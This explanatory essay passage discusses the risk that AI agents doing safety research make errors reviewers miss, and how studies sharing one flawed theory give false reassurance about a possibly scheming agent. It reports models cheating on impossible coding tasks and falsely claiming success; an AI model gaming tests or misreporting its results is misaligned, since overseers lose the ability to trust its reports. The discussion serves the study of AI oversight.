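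One concern is that developers will use AI agents to research whether the next, more capable AI is safe, and that reviewers will miss the agents' mistakes. This could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, because training them on reviewers' approval would not remove the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file *scheming_test.py* and so reveal the test's purpose to the model it is testing.

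People can catch some of today's failures because they know the answer in advance. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, where any claim of success must be false. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of such tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether an experiment supports a researcher's conclusion.

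Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new agent is secretly working against them, and they run ten studies to check. In each study, a safe agent always gets a reassuring result, and a dangerous one gets a reassuring result half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance that the agent is dangerous falls to about 0.01%.

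Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a dangerous agent would pass every study in that case, the remaining danger is about 1.1%, a hundred times higher. Running more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce that danger. Each result could be correct, so a reviewer who checked the studies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

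In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists gave up the ether, a substance that light waves supposedly travelled through, after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, and don't establish how often such errors would occur. But the limits of current experiments are consistent with their concern. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted model behaviour that benchmarks or auditing tools can measure. It warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

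Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test for methods of supervising such research. One is sandwiching, and the other uses research projects that people finished after a model's training data ended, so the outcome is known but the model hasn't seen it.

OpenAI's manuscripts could be used for a test of the second kind. The company keeps earlier versions public, so researchers could give evaluators the original versions of the 17 manuscripts it withdrew or revised, mixed with others that have Lean proofs. They could then measure how many faults the evaluators catch and how many sound proofs they reject. But the test would contain only faults that someone has already found, which may be easier to notice than undiscovered ones.
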